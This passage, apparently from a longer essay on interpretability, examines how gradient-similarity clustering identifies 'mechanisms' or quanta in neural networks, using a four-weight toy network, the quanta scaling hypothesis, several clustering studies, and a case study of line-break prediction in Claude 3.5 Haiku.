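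Neither reading would be much use in a language model, where most predictions depend at least slightly on a very large share of the weights. One response is to look for directions in the space of all weights instead of sets of individual weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) suggests, for example, that a single such direction could store the fact that the sky is blue, even if the neurons involved are spread across several layers.

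Another response is to measure the degree of dependence. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) cluster a language model's predictions using gradient similarity as a proxy for a shared mechanism. They reason that if a model uses the same module for two predictions, the loss gradients for the weights in that module should be similar. They measure similarity by the cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

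To calculate it here, let the loss be ½(*y* − *t*)², where *t* is the correct answer. The gradient of the loss is then the error, *y* − *t*, times the gradient of the output. In the order (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*), the gradients of the output are:

- for *x*₁, where *y* = *ab*: (*b*, *a*, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0);
- for *x*₂, where *y* = *ac*: (*c*, 0, *a*, 0) = (1, 0, 1, 0);
- for *x*₃, where *y* = *d*: (0, 0, 0, 1).

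The size of the error cancels out of the cosine, but its sign does not, so we assume that all three errors have the same sign. The gradients for *x*₁ and *x*₂ have a dot product of 1, and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/(√2·√2) = 0.5. The gradient for *x*₃ has a cosine of 0 with both.

A method that joins two predictions whenever their cosine exceeds 0.4 finds two mechanisms, one for *x*₁ and *x*₂ and one for *x*₃. With a threshold of 0.6 it finds three, and no property of the network is a reason to prefer one threshold over the other.

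If the output were too high for *x*₁ and too low for *x*₂, the cosine would be −0.5, although the network would be the same. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the gradient of the output instead of the loss. In the paper's sense, two inputs are similar if a training step that changes the output for one also changes the output for the other. To raise the output for *x*₁ by 0.1, the most direct step adds 0.05 to both *a* and *b*. The output for *x*₂ then rises by 0.05, half as much, and the output for *x*₃ stays the same.

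Training on *x*₁ affects the prediction for *x*₂ only through *a*, the weight they share. This connects shared parameters with the historical sense of shared data.

### The same function with different weights

Multiplying *a* by some number and dividing *b* and *c* by the same number keeps the products *ab* and *ac* at 1, so the network still gives the same output for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys symmetries, which are changes to the weights that don't change the function. The same kind of rescaling works in any network with two successive linear layers, in many networks with nonlinear units between the layers, and in the attention heads of transformers.

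The gradients do change. In general, the cosine between the gradients for *x*₁ and *x*₂ is

*bc* / √((*a*² + *b*²)(*a*² + *c*²)),

which simplifies to 1/(1 + *a*⁴) when *ab* = *ac* = 1. With *a* = 2 and *b* = *c* = 0.5 it falls to 1/17, or about 0.06. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = *c* = 2 it rises to 16/17, or about 0.94. By choosing *a*, we can get any value between 0 and 1, and therefore either verdict at any threshold in that range. The computation has not changed in any way that the criterion of shared computation considered above, and ablating each weight has the same effect as before.

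Swapping two hidden units, or flipping the signs of the weights on both sides of one, leaves all the cosines the same because it only reorders the gradients' components or flips their signs. Rescaling can change the cosines because it stretches some directions in weight space and shrinks others. A cosine depends on how distance is measured in that space, and *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) traces many inconsistencies of this kind to researchers leaving the choice of distance measure implicit. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) showed that the same rescaling can change several measures of how flat the loss is around a trained network without affecting how well the network generalises.

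The effect is large enough to matter in real models. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled pairs of weight matrices inside attention heads, checked that the predictions stayed the same, and ranked the heads by gradient size before and after. Across 66 tests, a median of one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In one model, accuracy after removing the lowest-ranked heads was 94.84 percent under one scaling and 50.92 percent, close to chance, under the other.

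Kim measured the sizes of gradients, not the cosines between them, so we can't infer from these results how much a clustering of predictions would change. But they suggest that the problem can arise without deliberate rescaling. In eight publicly available models, the paired matrices already differed in size, and balancing them required scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077. In the four-weight network, multiplying *a* by 0.837 and dividing *b* and *c* by it raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.67, enough to cross a threshold of 0.6.

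One remedy is to fix the scale by convention before measuring. Kim balances each pair so that both sides have the same overall size, which here means *a*² = *b*² + *c*² and gives a cosine of 1/3. Another is to multiply gradients by their weights, so that the scale factors cancel. Kim does this for whole blocks of weights. Doing it weight by weight here gives a cosine of 0.5 at every scaling. Charpiat and colleagues mention a third remedy, the natural gradient, which measures a change in the weights by how much it changes the network's outputs. Here it gives a cosine of 0.

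| Measure | Cosine between *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Mechanisms at threshold 0.4 | Mechanisms at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, all weights 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient, *a* = 2, *b* = *c* = 0.5 | 0.06 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient, *a* = 0.5, *b* = *c* = 2 | 0.94 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient after balancing | 0.33 | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times weight, any scaling | 0.50 | 2 | 3 |
| Natural gradient, any scaling | 0 | 3 | 3 |

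All three remedies remove the dependence on scale, but at a threshold of 0.4 they still disagree about the number of mechanisms.

The natural gradient gives 0 because it depends only on the function the network computes. That function multiplies each input by its own coefficient, and training can adjust any one coefficient without changing the others, so it makes no difference that two of the coefficients both contain *a*. In the same way, every example gets its own mechanism whenever no example's gradient is a combination of the other examples' gradients, which is easy to arrange in a network with far more weights than examples. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) reports a similar problem for comparisons of activations. A measure that is unchanged by every invertible linear transformation gives the same result for all representations that have at least as many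 dimensions as the dataset has examples.

Training depends on scale, so it would also be wrong to treat scale as pure noise. A step that raises the output for *x*₁ by 0.1 raises the output for *x*₂ by about 0.006 at *a* = 2 and by about 0.094 at *a* = 0.5. The two networks compute the same function now but would learn differently from the next example. The plain gradient is therefore a reasonable measure of how training on one input affects another, which is close to the historical sense of shared data. It is a poor measure of what the network currently computes, and anyone using it for that should at least check whether the clusters stay the same after rescaling.

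### Similarity without groups

Connect the same four weights differently, so that

*y* = *a*·*b*·*x*₁ + *b*·*c*·*x*₂ + *c*·*d*·*x*₃.

With all weights equal to 1 and one input on at a time, the predictions depend on {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*c*, *d*}. The cosine is 0.5 between *x*₁ and *x*₂ and between *x*₂ and *x*₃, but 0 between *x*₁ and *x*₃. At a threshold of 0.4, similarity is therefore not transitive, since *x*₁ is similar to *x*₂ and *x*₂ is similar to *x*₃, but *x*₁ is not similar to *x*₃.

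Most clustering algorithms return a partition, which puts every item in exactly one group. Being in the same group is transitive, but these similarities are not, so each of the five ways to partition three items gets at least one pair wrong. Putting all three predictions in one group implies that *x*₁ and *x*₃ share a mechanism, although they have no weight in common. Grouping *x*₂ with only one of its neighbours leaves out what it shares with the other.

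Shared computation has the same problem. The sorting algorithm quicksort starts by choosing one element of a list and dividing the rest into smaller and larger elements. Some versions choose the median of three elements. Blass and colleagues point out that using a few more elements hardly seems to make a new algorithm, but if we keep adding them, the program eventually has to find the median of the entire list. That is practically as hard as sorting the list, and few people would still call the result ordinary quicksort.

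The natural response is to let groups overlap. Carnap did this with what he called similarity circles, the largest possible sets in which every two members are similar. In the example above, the circles are {*x*₁, *x*₂} and {*x*₂, *x*₃}, which seems right.

Similarity circles can still group predictions that have no weight common to all of them. Suppose three predictions depend on {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} and {*a*, *c*}, with equal gradients on each weight. Every pair has a cosine of 0.5, so all three form one circle. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Policing the Aufbau*, illustrates it with four moments of experience in which every two have something in common, such as a smell of skunk or a cello tone, but nothing is common to all four.

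Three predictions that depend on {*a*, *b*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *d*} do have a common core, *a*, and every pair again has a cosine of 0.5. An algorithm that receives only the table of cosines therefore cannot distinguish this case from the imperfect community. Leitgeb's general explanation is that a similarity relation between a fixed number of things cannot carry all the information about which qualities they have. Interpretability researchers also have the gradients, so they can check which weights all members of a group share.

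A partition would be harmless if each prediction depended on a single mechanism. Borrowing terms from genetics, Michaud and colleagues call a prediction "monogenic" if it depends on only one quantum and "polygenic" if it depends on several. Their clustering assumes that every prediction is monogenic, which they call "likely unrealistic".

### Nested, overlapping and compositional skills

If groups can overlap, we also need terms for how they relate. A skill is an ability that helps a model on some set of inputs, regardless of which parts of the network implement it. For a skill *S*, let *I*(*S*) be the inputs on which it helps and *P*(*S*) the parts that implement it. Two skills *S* and *T* can be related in the following ways.

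- *S* is nested in *T* by inputs if *I*(*S*) lies wholly inside *I*(*T*), and nested by parts if *P*(*S*) lies wholly inside *P*(*T*).
- *S* and *T* overlap if *P*(*S*) and *P*(*T*) have some parts in common and neither contains the other.
- *S* and *T* are compositional if *T* uses an output of *S*, so that changing what *S* computes changes what *T* does.

In the original four-weight network, copying *x*₁ and copying *x*₂ are overlapping skills, because both use *a* and each also uses a weight of its own. When only one of *x*₁ and *x*₂ is on at a time, the two skills never help on the same input.

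Skills can be nested by inputs without being nested by parts. Suppose *x*₂ is on in half the data, and *x*₃ is on in only some of those cases. Then copying *x*₂ helps on every input where copying *x*₃ helps. But copying *x*₃ uses *d*, and copying *x*₂ uses *a* and *c*, so they share no weights.

The reverse is possible too. Add a fourth input that skips *b* and *c*:

*y* = *a*·(*b*·*x*₁ + *c*·*x*₂ + *x*₄) + *d*·*x*₃.

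Copying *x*₄ uses only *a*, so it is nested by parts in copying *x*₁, which uses *a* and *b*. If *x*₁ and *x*₄ are never on together, neither skill is nested in the other by inputs.

GPT-2's skill of copying names in sentences about giving is nested by inputs in its skill of copying names, because of how we described the two skills. We have to test whether it is also nested by parts, even though that may seem obvious, because the model might handle sentences about giving with some additional heads or with different ones.

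Composition also raises the question of which parts belong to a skill. In the original network, one step forms the sum *b*·*x*₁ + *c*·*x*₂ and the next multiplies it by *a*. If we count each step as a skill, the two skills are compositional and share no weights. But if a skill's parts include everything it relies on, the second skill uses *a*, *b* and *c*, and the first is nested inside it. Gradient similarity in effect adopts this wider convention, because the gradient of the loss covers every weight that affected the output, including those in earlier steps.

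Michaud and colleagues model quanta as independent, but suggest that a hierarchy of dependencies might be more accurate. Gradient similarity alone could not recover such a hierarchy, because the cosine between two gradients is the same in either order and so cannot show which of two skills uses the other's output.

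## Clustering 10,000 predictions: how the number of clusters sets what is found

Michaud and colleagues used gradient similarity to sort 10,000 predictions by a language model into clusters, which they hoped would correspond to quanta. They had to choose the number of clusters in advance.

### The quanta hypothesis

When researchers train larger networks, the average loss usually falls smoothly towards a floor. The remaining distance follows a power law, meaning that it is proportional to *N*^(−α), where *N* is the number of weights and α is a constant. Individual abilities often look different, because a small model may fail at something completely while a larger one suddenly succeeds. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues proposed that the smooth curve is an average over many sudden steps. Their hypothesis has three parts:

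- Problems such as predicting text break down into discrete skills and pieces of knowledge, the quanta, and a network has either learned a given quantum or not.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequencies with which predictions need the quanta follow a power law.

Suppose the *k*-th most useful quantum helps on a fraction of predictions proportional to *k*^(−(α+1)). Suppose also that each prediction needs only one quantum, and that learning a quantum always lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta still loses out on the predictions that need the others, so its distance from the floor is proportional to

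Σ_(*k*>*n*) *k*^(−(α+1)) ≈ *n*^(−α)/α.

If every quantum takes up the same number of weights, *n* is proportional to *N*, and the loss follows the power law *N*^(−α).

So the scaling of the loss predicts how often a model uses its skills. Michaud and colleagues measured α as 0.083 on six language models from the Pythia family, excluding a seventh, larger model that did not fit the curve. The frequencies of the quanta should therefore fall with an exponent of about −1.08.

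*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the hypothesis to derive a formula for how model size and the amount of data together limit the loss. The derivation needs only the number of quanta a model has learned. For interpretability we would also need to know which quanta they are, and Michaud and colleagues developed a method, Quanta Discovery from Gradients, to identify them.

### From 10,000 tokens to 400 clusters

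The method takes a lot of computation, so "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" applies it only to the smallest Pythia model, which has 19 million weights outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The paper uses 10,000 tokens from the test portion of the Pile, the collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. The model's loss on each of these tokens was below 0.1 nats, meaning it gave the correct token a probability above about 90 percent. The model may have no mechanism for predicting tokens on which it does badly. The paper also suggests that a prediction with very low loss is more likely to depend on a single quantum.

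They excluded any token that completed a three-token sequence already present in the text. A model can predict such tokens by copying, and they are so common that they might have crowded out other skills. The method had also had trouble grouping them together in early experiments. This is a reason for caution about the method, because such copying, called induction, is one of the most thoroughly studied mechanisms in language models.

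The rest of the procedure has five steps:

1. For each token *i*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights in the attention and MLP layers.
2. Divide the gradient by its length, so that only its direction matters.
3. For each pair of tokens, compute the cosine *C*ᵢⱼ between their gradients.
4. Convert the cosine to an angular similarity, 1 − arccos(*C*ᵢⱼ)/π.
5. Give the table of similarities to a spectral clustering algorithm and ask for 400 clusters.

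The angular similarity in step 4 is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for perpendicular gradients and 0 for opposite ones. In the four-weight network with all weights equal to 1, the cosine of 0.5 between *x*₁ and *x*₂ becomes an angular similarity of 0.67, while *x*₃ has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them. Converting cosines to angular similarities keeps the pairs in the same order of similarity, but rescaling the weights can still change the result.

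Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar tokens. It tries to divide the points into *k* groups so that the links within each group are strong compared with the links between groups. Finding the best division exactly is too hard, so the algorithm approximates it. It computes *k* eigenvectors of a matrix built from the similarities, which give each token *k* coordinates. A simpler algorithm, *k*-means, then places *k* centres among the tokens, assigns each token to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its group. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing.

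The number of clusters therefore sets both how many groups the algorithm forms and how many coordinates it uses to form them. Going from 400 clusters to 401 can split one cluster in two and also move tokens between the others.

### What the clusters contain

Michaud and colleagues found that many but not all clusters showed some coherent behaviour. In one, the model continues a numbered sequence, and the correct number differs between examples. In another, it predicts line breaks in text with a limited line length.

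Most clusters contain predictions of a single token. The researchers read through them and found that the examples in a cluster usually shared more than the token, such as a reason for predicting it. But the gradient calculation starts from the difference between the model's output and the correct token and works backwards through the layers, so two predictions of the same token start with similar signals, whatever happened earlier in the network. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the input and output tables partly to reduce this influence, but that cannot remove it from the other layers. The influence may also explain why copying was hard to cluster, since a copied token can be any token.

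They also applied the method to a model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, again with 400 clusters. One cluster contains predictions of "time" after "Once upon a", another contains predictions of a comma after phrases such as "One day", and a third contains predictions of the opening of a quotation. A fourth seems to involve choosing the right noun when the story has already mentioned it. The first cluster covers a single memorised phrase, while the fourth covers many nouns in many situations. Clusters from the same run can differ this much in breadth because the algorithm produces a narrow cluster where many examples are nearly identical and a broad one where they are more varied.

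The incoherent clusters are partly a result of the procedure. In a 2023 interview, *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud explained that the algorithm has to assign every token to a cluster, so some clusters are low quality, and suggested that perhaps 200 are usable. He also said that the researchers "enforce this discreteness" by clustering. Even if the model's skills blended into one another, spectral clustering would still return 400 separate groups.

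A person has to read a cluster and recognise a behaviour in it to call it coherent. The method doesn't need anyone to choose a behaviour in advance, but its first evaluation relied on people's ideas of what counts as a behaviour.

### Merging and dividing

Choosing the number of clusters has the same effect as setting a similarity threshold. In the four-weight network with all weights equal to 1, requesting two clusters gives the same groups as a threshold of 0.4, and requesting three gives the same groups as a threshold of 0.6.

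To understand their method's errors, Michaud and colleagues built a larger example with known groups. They created 1,000 artificial subtasks, gave each a random direction to represent its typical gradient, and generated examples by adding noise. In the basic version, the *i*-th subtask has 1,000/*i* examples, rounded down, so the first has 1,000 and every subtask after the 500th has one. They then used the algorithm to sort the examples into 100, 200 or 500 clusters.

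None of these numbers can be right, because there are 1,000 subtasks. With 200 clusters, even perfect gradients would leave many subtasks sharing a cluster. Asking for 1,000 clusters would make a perfect answer possible but wouldn't guarantee it, because with enough noise the algorithm could split the largest subtask into several clusters and still merge small ones.

Nobody knows the number of subtasks in a language model. More clusters might separate commas after "One day" from commas after "Soon", while fewer might merge both with commas after other opening phrases. Each of these groups could be a sensible entry in a list of skills. Michaud and colleagues say it is unclear in advance how many clusters to use, and they used 400 for the examples they showed.

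### A power law from many runs

They still wanted to test whether the cluster sizes followed the predicted power law. They ran the clustering with many numbers of clusters, sorted each run's clusters from largest to smallest, and plotted size against rank on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line on such a plot, and the line's slope is the exponent.

Some of the curves were not straight, and the slope of a single curve depends on the number of clusters and on which part is measured. But together the curves had a fairly clear outer edge, or envelope, with a slope of about −1.24 between ranks 100 and 1,000, compared with the predicted −1.08.

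The researchers used the artificial subtasks to test whether this procedure is reliable. With 1,000 dimensions and a lot of noise, the subtasks produced curves with the same sag and sudden drop as the language model's. When the researchers varied the true exponent, the slope of the envelope changed with it, with errors of around 0.2. They concluded that the language model result is uncertain by at least 0.2, so the difference of 0.16 is within the margin of error.

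This is weak support for the hypothesis. The similar curves show that noise could explain why the language model's curves are not straight. But the artificial data always contained separate subtasks, so we can't infer from it what the curves would look like for a model without discrete skills.

A second check went worse. Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on 500 subtasks, setting the subtasks' frequencies to follow a power law with an exponent of −1.4. Each subtask was to say whether three particular bits contained an odd or even number of 1s. The gradients of examples from the same subtask were more similar on average, as hoped, but the envelope's slope was about −1.1, too shallow by 0.3. The language model's slope was already steeper than predicted. If the method flattened that slope by the same amount, the language model's true exponent would be around −1.5, well away from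 the prediction.

The choice of tokens adds to the doubt. The scaling exponent describes the average loss, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, but the clusters contain only tokens with losses below about 0.14 bits. Tokens with a loss near zero are the most common, but they contribute little to the average. Removing copied sequences also removed some of the model's most frequent predictions. The sample may therefore have different proportions of quanta from ordinary text.

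If 1,000 quanta occurred in the sample in exactly the predicted proportions, the most common would account for about 1,700 of the 10,000 tokens, the hundredth for about 12 and the thousandth for about one. Much of the slope would then depend on clusters with only a few members.

The envelope is also hard to reconcile with the list of 400 clusters. If the ranks up to 1,000 correspond to quanta, the list must have merged many of them. If 400 is about the right number, much of the envelope beyond rank 400 comes from runs that split real skills. The envelope estimates how sizes are distributed without deciding which clusters are real, so it can't help us choose a list.

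### Predictions that need several skills

Putting each token in exactly one cluster makes sense only if predictions are monogenic, meaning that each depends on one quantum. Michaud and colleagues looked for evidence of this by comparing the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about ten million tokens. The loss on a monogenic token should stay high in the smaller models and drop sharply at the size where models learn its quantum. They found tokens like this, but on most tokens the loss improved at several sizes, which suggests that most are polygenic, depending on several quanta.

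That reading assumes that larger models keep the quanta of smaller ones and add more. Gradual improvement could also mean that learning is not discrete. Some of the sharp drops could be accidents of training, since the comparison used only one training run for each model size. The researchers therefore had reasons to doubt their classification of individual tokens, but none of these reasons justifies assuming that most tokens are monogenic.

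The filter for low loss may have helped, but a confident prediction can still need several skills. For example, GPT-2 small needed several groups of attention heads with different functions to predict "Mary" in the indirect object task.

Suppose two quanta have perpendicular gradients of equal length, and the gradient of a polygenic token, one that needs both, is their sum. The token then has an angular similarity of 0.75 both with tokens that need only the first quantum and with tokens that need only the second. The algorithm has to assign it to one group or the other, although neither is a better fit.

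If many tokens use both quanta and we ask for more clusters, those tokens may form a cluster of their own, so that two quanta produce three clusters. Ten quanta that occur singly or in pairs could produce 55 clusters, one for each quantum and one for each pair. The extra clusters would be coherent, and a person reading them all might see 55 skills, so coherence is not enough to show that a cluster corresponds to one quantum.

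### Setting the number of mechanisms directly

*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) looks for different mechanisms behind the same answer. Its example is an image classifier that labels pictures of both a single fish and a shoal as "goldfish". The method is only partly task-agnostic, because the user chooses the label, but it must divide the predictions of that label without further help.

The method first looks in each layer for critical neurons, the neurons whose activations together carry the most information about the output. It then groups the images by these activations, using *k*-means or one of two other standard algorithms. The user supplies *K*, which Vu and colleagues describe as the target number of mechanisms.

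They tested the method on networks in which they had tried to plant a known number of mechanisms. They trained a network to recognise the ten handwritten digits, then retrained it to classify them only as odd or even. If the retrained network still recognises individual digits before classifying them, it should have at least five mechanisms for each class. They measured how uncertain an image's digit remains once its cluster is known. This uncertainty was lowest at *K* = 5, as they had expected.

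On photographs of animals and objects, the best number of clusters was less distinct. Vu and colleagues suggested that the network might have many more mechanisms than there were original categories. That may be true, but it means the test could not determine how many mechanisms there were.

Dividing a cluster can never increase the measured uncertainty, which falls to zero if every image has its own cluster, so a low value can't by itself identify the right number of clusters. Calculating the measure also requires the digit labels, which stand in for the planted mechanisms, and nobody has such labels for an ordinary network. For the goldfish images, the researchers set *K* to 4 and highlighted two of the four clusters, one with single fish and one with shoals.

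Still, a clustering can be useful even if the number of clusters doesn't match the number of mechanisms. Vu and colleagues applied the method to a network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. When this network reported pneumonia, it was right 60.6 percent of the time overall, but only 36.7 percent in one cluster and 91.3 percent in another. A doctor could use that difference to decide which results to check, whether or not either cluster contains a single mechanism.

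### The same model with other vectors

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also used the smallest Pythia model, but their aim was to find behaviours automatically and then find the circuit behind each. To find behaviours, they clustered predictions as Michaud and colleagues had done, trying several kinds of vector in place of the gradients.

Some of these vectors use features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks that learn to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

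| What each vector contains | When two predictions are similar |
|---|---|
| Activations | The network is in a similar internal state |
| Activations of dictionary features | The same features are active |
| Estimated effects of setting activations to zero | The same activations matter for the correct answer |
| Estimated effects of setting dictionary features to zero | The same features matter for the correct answer |
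| Gradients with respect to the weights | Similar changes to the weights would improve both |

These definitions can give different results even in the four-weight network. If we record the sum *b*·*x*₁ + *c*·*x*₂ and the output as activations, *x*₁ and *x*₂ have identical vectors, so their cosine is 1. Their gradients have a cosine of 0.5, because the network uses different weights to produce the same sum from each input. Three clusters are enough to separate the inputs by gradients, but no number would separate them by these activations.

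In a language model, activations also carry information that the current prediction does not use. A text about chemistry and a text about cooking may leave the model in very different states even if it predicts the next comma in the same way. Effects on the correct answer should be less sensitive to this unused information. The researcher also has to decide whether to use only the last few positions in the text or to add up the vectors from all positions. Adding them up probably gives the general subject more weight.

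*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) later found a large difference of this kind. Clustering tokens by how their loss changed during training revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens. Splitting each loss curve into components before clustering revealed a similar skill and several others.

For every kind of vector except gradients, Marks and colleagues clustered 8,192 predictions and chose the number of clusters that gave the most clusters with more than one context. A very small number gives few clusters of any kind, and a very large number puts most predictions in clusters of their own, so the best value lies in between. This rule removes the need to choose by eye, but it favours the finest division that still groups predictions together. With twice as many predictions, more of the fine distinctions would have at least two examples,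 and the rule would probably select a larger number for the same model.

After clustering, they looked for a circuit for each cluster, which let them check what the cluster contained. Cluster 475 consists of predictions of "to" before a verb. Its circuit contains two mechanisms, although the cluster had looked like one. One handles words that an infinitive can directly follow, as in "They were excited to", and the other handles the object of a verb, as in "They asked us to". They share some early steps and both affect the output, but are partly separate. Cluster 382, which continues numbered sequences, combines general features for finding the next number with narrow features that recognise a particular number from earlier in the text.

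More clusters might separate the two mechanisms in the first case, since they seem to apply to different sentences. They would not separate the two in the second case if the general and narrow features work together on the same predictions, because each prediction would still depend on both mechanisms however the predictions were divided.

The circuits do not provide a final count either, because Marks and colleagues kept only features whose estimated effects exceeded a threshold, and they used different thresholds for these two clusters. They say that how to evaluate such clusters and circuits is an important open problem.

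### Whether a statistical test could choose the number

One standard way to choose the number of clusters is to check stability under resampling. A researcher would cluster several random subsets of the tokens and measure how often two tokens grouped together in one subset are also grouped together in another. Clusters that exist only because of noise should mostly not reappear.

This would be worth doing for Quanta Discovery from Gradients, especially because it could help identify the low-quality clusters. But more than one number of clusters can be stable. If the data contain three well-separated groups, each made of three well-separated subgroups, both three and nine clusters will survive resampling. Resampling can also miss a real quantum if the skill is rare. A quantum with one example among 10,000 tokens is missing from about half of all subsets of 5,000, so it can't form a stable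 cluster.

We could also choose the number of clusters by testing predictions on held-out data. For example, we could calculate each cluster's average gradient from some tokens and measure how well these averages describe the gradients of new tokens. Too few clusters would describe them badly, and too many would fit noise in the first set. This test could penalise clusters that only look coherent to a person reading them. The best number would still depend on the amount of data, because with more examples we can reliably estimate finer differences. If gradients varied continuously, the best number could keep growing as we added tokens.

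The best set of clusters also depends on what the clusters are supposed to predict. Instead of testing how well they predict gradients, we could remove the parts of the network that matter for a cluster and check whether this damages new predictions assigned to that cluster more than it damages others. That would be closer to a test for a shared mechanism. But the clusters that best predict the effects of removing parts may not be the ones that best predict the effects of further training, so we have to decide what the clusters are for.

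Hierarchical clustering produces a tree in which small clusters join to form larger ones, so researchers don't have to settle on one number of clusters. This suits nested skills, because a researcher could keep "copies names" and "copies names in sentences about giving" at different levels. To count the skills, though, we still have to cut the tree somewhere. One of the algorithms Vu and colleagues used is hierarchical, and they cut its tree at their chosen *K*. A tree also can't represent skills that partly overlap, because each branch joins only one larger branch.

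These tests could rule out bad clusterings, but they did not identify a single correct number of clusters, and more recent papers have not solved this problem. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found by such methods often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the hypothesis usually treats skills as independent.

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) represents skills as principal components rather than clusters. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a set of vectors varies most, so one example can score highly on several skills. Training a language model on data selected using one direction, which the researchers interpreted as elementary numeric computation, raised its average accuracy on three mathematics tests to 44.8 percent, compared with 40.7 percent after training on randomly selected data.

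Principal components are also more stable than spectral clusters when the number changes, because computing ten instead of five leaves the first five unchanged. The researchers still had to choose how many to examine, and they chose ten in one model and five in another. Because principal components must be perpendicular, they cannot exactly match both of two skills that use similar directions in the model.

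## Line breaking in language models: one skill, many features

One of the 400 clusters that Michaud and colleagues found in the smallest Pythia model contains predictions of line breaks in text with a limited line length. Two years later, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied the same skill in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger language model. They found dozens of features related to line breaking and several steps of computation.

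Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed width. To predict where a line will break, a model has to compute how many characters the current line contains, how long the document's lines can be, and whether the next word fits. The input doesn't give any of this directly, because the model receives each token as an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate its length. In the researchers' main example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line, which ends in "also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line, whereas a space and "tin" would fit because they would make only 46.

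### Counting characters along a curve

The count begins with attention heads in Haiku's first layer. Each of these heads attends only to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over the most recent tokens. The attention still on the line break therefore roughly indicates how many tokens the line contains so far, and the head adjusts its estimate if those tokens are longer or shorter than average. The heads switch at different points, and the model adds their estimates together. The combined output of five such heads predicts the character count with an *R*² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), and 11 heads from the first two layers reach 0.97.

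To see how Haiku represents the count, Gurnee and colleagues averaged its activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions capture 95 percent of the variation among these averages. Within the space they span, the averages lie along a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts next to each other. The researchers call such a curve a manifold, a term that also covers curved surfaces. They argue that it is an efficient compromise. On a straight line, 150 counts would be too close together to distinguish unless the line were extremely long, and giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions.

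The researchers first noticed the count through individual features. In a dictionary of 10 million features, ten respond smoothly to the number of characters in the line. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases. Two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. The ten features cover overlapping segments of the curve. Reconstructing the activations from these ten alone gives almost the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

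The researchers tested in two ways whether Haiku uses this curve. When they set the activations in the subspace to zero in one early layer, the loss rose substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count. Changing only the subspace's six dimensions was enough to change whether Haiku predicted a line break.

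### Comparing the count with the line width

Haiku represents the length of each completed line on a second curve, at the line-break token. It then has to compare this length with the current count.

An attention head multiplies the activations at the current position by one matrix and those at earlier positions by another, and attends where the dot product of the results is large. In what the researchers call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The cosine between a count and any line width is at most about 0.25 before the rotation, but the highest cosine is close to 1 afterwards. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, and the same matrices work for every line width.

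One boundary head is not enough, because it can produce similar outputs with 5 characters remaining and with 17. Haiku uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant values. These sums lie on a third curve, which represents the number of characters remaining and lies mostly in two dimensions. Zeroing this subspace again mainly affected line-break prediction, and moving the activations along the curve changed whether Haiku predicted a line break.

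Later layers combine the number of characters remaining in the line with the length of the word that Haiku is about to predict. The two quantities occupy nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers calculated such a boundary from average activations and used it to classify real tokens. It ranked a randomly chosen line break above a randomly chosen other token 91 percent of the time. The researchers think the full decision is more complicated, partly because some words consist of several tokens.

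### One mechanism, several in sequence, or ten

In Haiku, the same predictions depend on the count, the comparison and the final decision, so the criterion of present use puts all three in one mechanism. Gradient clustering could not have separated them either, because it groups predictions rather than weights. Using more clusters might separate emails from source code, but it could not produce a cluster for counting alone.

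Line breaking involves several mechanisms under the criterion of shared computation, since adding up lengths is a different algorithm from comparing two numbers. They are compositional because each step uses the output of the one before. Counting also seems useful outside line breaking. Haiku has features for how much space was left on a line that ended early. These help it predict the first word of the next line, because a word short enough to fit in that space would have gone on the previous line.

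Some of the heads involved also have other uses. In records of changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where the count may need to restart, and heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to this string instead. Inserting it into the "aluminum" prompt drew these heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of a new one. The researchers tried 180 two-character strings in the same positions. Most had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly strings that occur in code or are used to separate pieces of text.

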